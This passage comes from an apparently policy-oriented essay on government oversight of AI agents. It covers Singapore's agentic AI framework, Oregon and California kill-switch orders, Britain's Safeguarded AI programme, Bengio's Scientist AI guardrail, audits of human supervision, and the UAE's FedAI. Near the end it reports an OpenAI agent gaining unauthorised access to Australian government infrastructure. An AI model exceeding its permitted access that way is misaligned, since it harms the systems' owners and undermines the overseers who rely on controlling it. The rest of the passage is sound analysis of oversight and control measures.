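Singapore has written some of the most detailed official advice on agents. Its Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary and addresses organisations in general, so government ministries can use it too. It advises them to decide first whether a task suits an agent, considering how much error the task can tolerate, what data and outside systems the agent would reach, and whether anyone could reverse its actions. It then advises them to limit the agent's tools and permissions to what the task needs.

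The framework also asks organisations to require human approval at set checkpoints, particularly before high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to check that the approvers are paying attention. That last recommendation addresses automation bias more directly than Article 14 of the EU AI Act does.

An organisation that followed this advice could still run the test system, the general-purpose agent that works alone over a weekend. It might let the agent write code and draft emails but require a manager to approve every large payment. The agent would then work more like a tool when handling those payments and remain autonomous in its other tasks. Singapore treats autonomy as a setting that each organisation adjusts for each task, whereas Aguirre wants developers to prove that a highly capable general agent is safe before they build it.

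In Oregon, Governor Tina Kotek has used procurement more directly. Her executive order of 23 September 2026 requires the state's chief information officer to develop criteria for independent safety reviews of AI, and directs the state to assess whether a "kill switch" requirement for frontier models is viable, according to Whole Community News' *Oregon executive order advances AI safety, oversight* (2026), which reprints the governor's statement. The officer has until 22 December to submit a proposal for carrying out the order. The order builds on a June state policy that requires "clear lines of human responsibility" for all AI systems (State of Oregon (2026)).

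Procurement rules have an advantage over the bills in Congress because a governor can impose them without a legislature's approval. If Oregon made a shutdown function a condition of its contracts, companies that wanted those contracts would have to build one, perhaps for all their customers. But the state is a small buyer in a large market, and a company could choose to forgo its contracts. Kotek describes her order as a stopgap until the Oregon Legislature and Congress act.

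California, home to several leading AI developers, took a similar step five days earlier. Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to report by 16 November on whether a mandatory kill switch was feasible, according to The Korea Times' *California governor signs executive order to develop AI 'kill switch'* (2026). Neither order requires a kill switch. Newsom had also issued an order in the spring encouraging state employees to use AI more, with safeguards, while more than 20 departments and agencies worked on an assistant called Poppy.

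### Public money for bounded designs

Britain has made the clearest public investment in something like tool AI. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government body that funds ambitious research, set aside £59 million for a programme called Safeguarded AI. The programme aims to let people use powerful AI in critical systems with a mathematical guarantee.

For example, to build an AI that balances an electricity grid, engineers first write a mathematical model of the grid and specify precisely what must not happen, such as a blackout. A powerful AI then proposes a controller, with a proof that, according to the model, the chance of a blackout stays below an agreed number. A much simpler program checks the proof, and if it holds, the controller may run. If the real grid starts to behave differently from the model, a backup takes over.

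The result resembles the guarantee that Aguirre demands. The controller acts by itself, within bounds, so it isn't a tool in Karnofsky's sense. The proof depends on the model of the grid, so it doesn't cover a storm that the engineers forgot to include. Nobody knows how to write such a model for an agent that negotiates with suppliers.

ARIA originally planned to give about £18 million of the money to a new organisation that would develop the machine-learning part of the programme. It seems to have dropped that plan in late 2025 and focused instead on mathematical tools that engineers could apply more widely. If so, the programme is now more a way of checking commercial AI than an alternative to it.

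The sums are small compared with British spending on AI in general. In its June 2025 spending review, the government promised £2 billion for its AI action plan, including up to £500 million for a unit to support British AI companies. Safeguarded AI's budget is about 3% of that £2 billion, though the comparison is rough because the periods differ and safety researchers also use public computing power. The AI Security Institute, which tests other people's models, receives about £66 million a year, more than Safeguarded AI's entire budget.

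Yoshua Bengio, who became Safeguarded AI's scientific director in 2024, is developing a more radical design at LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. His Scientist AI would have two parts. One would generate possible explanations of the evidence and estimate how likely each is. The other would answer questions by weighing those explanations, and would give a realistic estimate of the uncertainty in each answer. Neither part would be trained to bring about any result in the world.

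Bengio also proposes using Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. Before an agent acted, the system would estimate the chance that the action would cause serious harm and block it if that chance exceeded a limit. Customers who want agents would then have a reason to buy Scientist AI, but the guardrail would also make agents easier to sell.

LawZero started in June 2025 with about $30 million from philanthropic donors, including the Future of Life Institute and its co-founder Jaan Tallinn. It is unconfirmed whether any government has since given LawZero a direct grant. Canada has supported Bengio's work indirectly through a publicly funded research chair and Mila, the Montreal AI institute he founded. But Canada's 2024 budget promised C$2 billion for AI computing power, 40 times the C$50 million it promised for a national AI safety institute.

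### Telling a supervised agent from an unsupervised one

These purchases and budgets suggest that governments reject the tool-only idea when following it would mean giving something up. But a closely supervised agent may still serve officials as a tool does. If an agent prepares a permit and an official who understands the case decides whether to grant it, the agent's role differs little from that of Karnofsky's route planner.

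Adoption targets don't show whether officials really supervise AI agents, because an agency could reach 50% with or without real supervision. It would help to know what share of decisions take effect before an official reviews them, and how long officials spend on the rest. Auditors could also test supervision by adding, say, 200 wrong decisions to an agent's output. If officials correct 180 of them before they take effect, the supervision is real, but if they correct only 20, it is mostly a formality, even if the logs are complete.

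McMullen, who runs a technology company in this field, argues in *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test* that an agent's authority should cover one task, expire on a set date and end everywhere as soon as someone withdraws it. He also wants records that an auditor can verify without relying on the supplier. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to infrastructure behind an Australian government statistics portal, and the agency responsible learned of it only in September, from OpenAI.

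Karnofsky expected people to give software more freedom as it proved reliable, so a shrinking list of forbidden services wouldn't by itself show that officials had given up control. It would be worrying if the UAE opened the excluded 30% without publishing error rates, especially as the deadline approached and ministers' assessments depended on speed. In Computer Weekly's *UAE's push towards agentic AI raises stakes for governance and accountability*, consultant Aben Pagar of Konexo says many frameworks in the region are clear as strategy but still maturing in daily operations.

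FedAI, the Emirati government's platform for agents, gives ministries access to commercial and open-source models, and 17 companies have joined it as partners (Gokulan (2026), in *UAE's next AI leap*). Aguirre would probably accept an agent that could only renew passports, because it would be narrow. But if that agent runs on a general-purpose model, only its instructions and permissions make it narrow, and an administrator could widen them quickly. Close supervision can make such a system serve as a tool, but it would not meet Aguirre's definition of a passive system, which has to stay passive even after modest modification.
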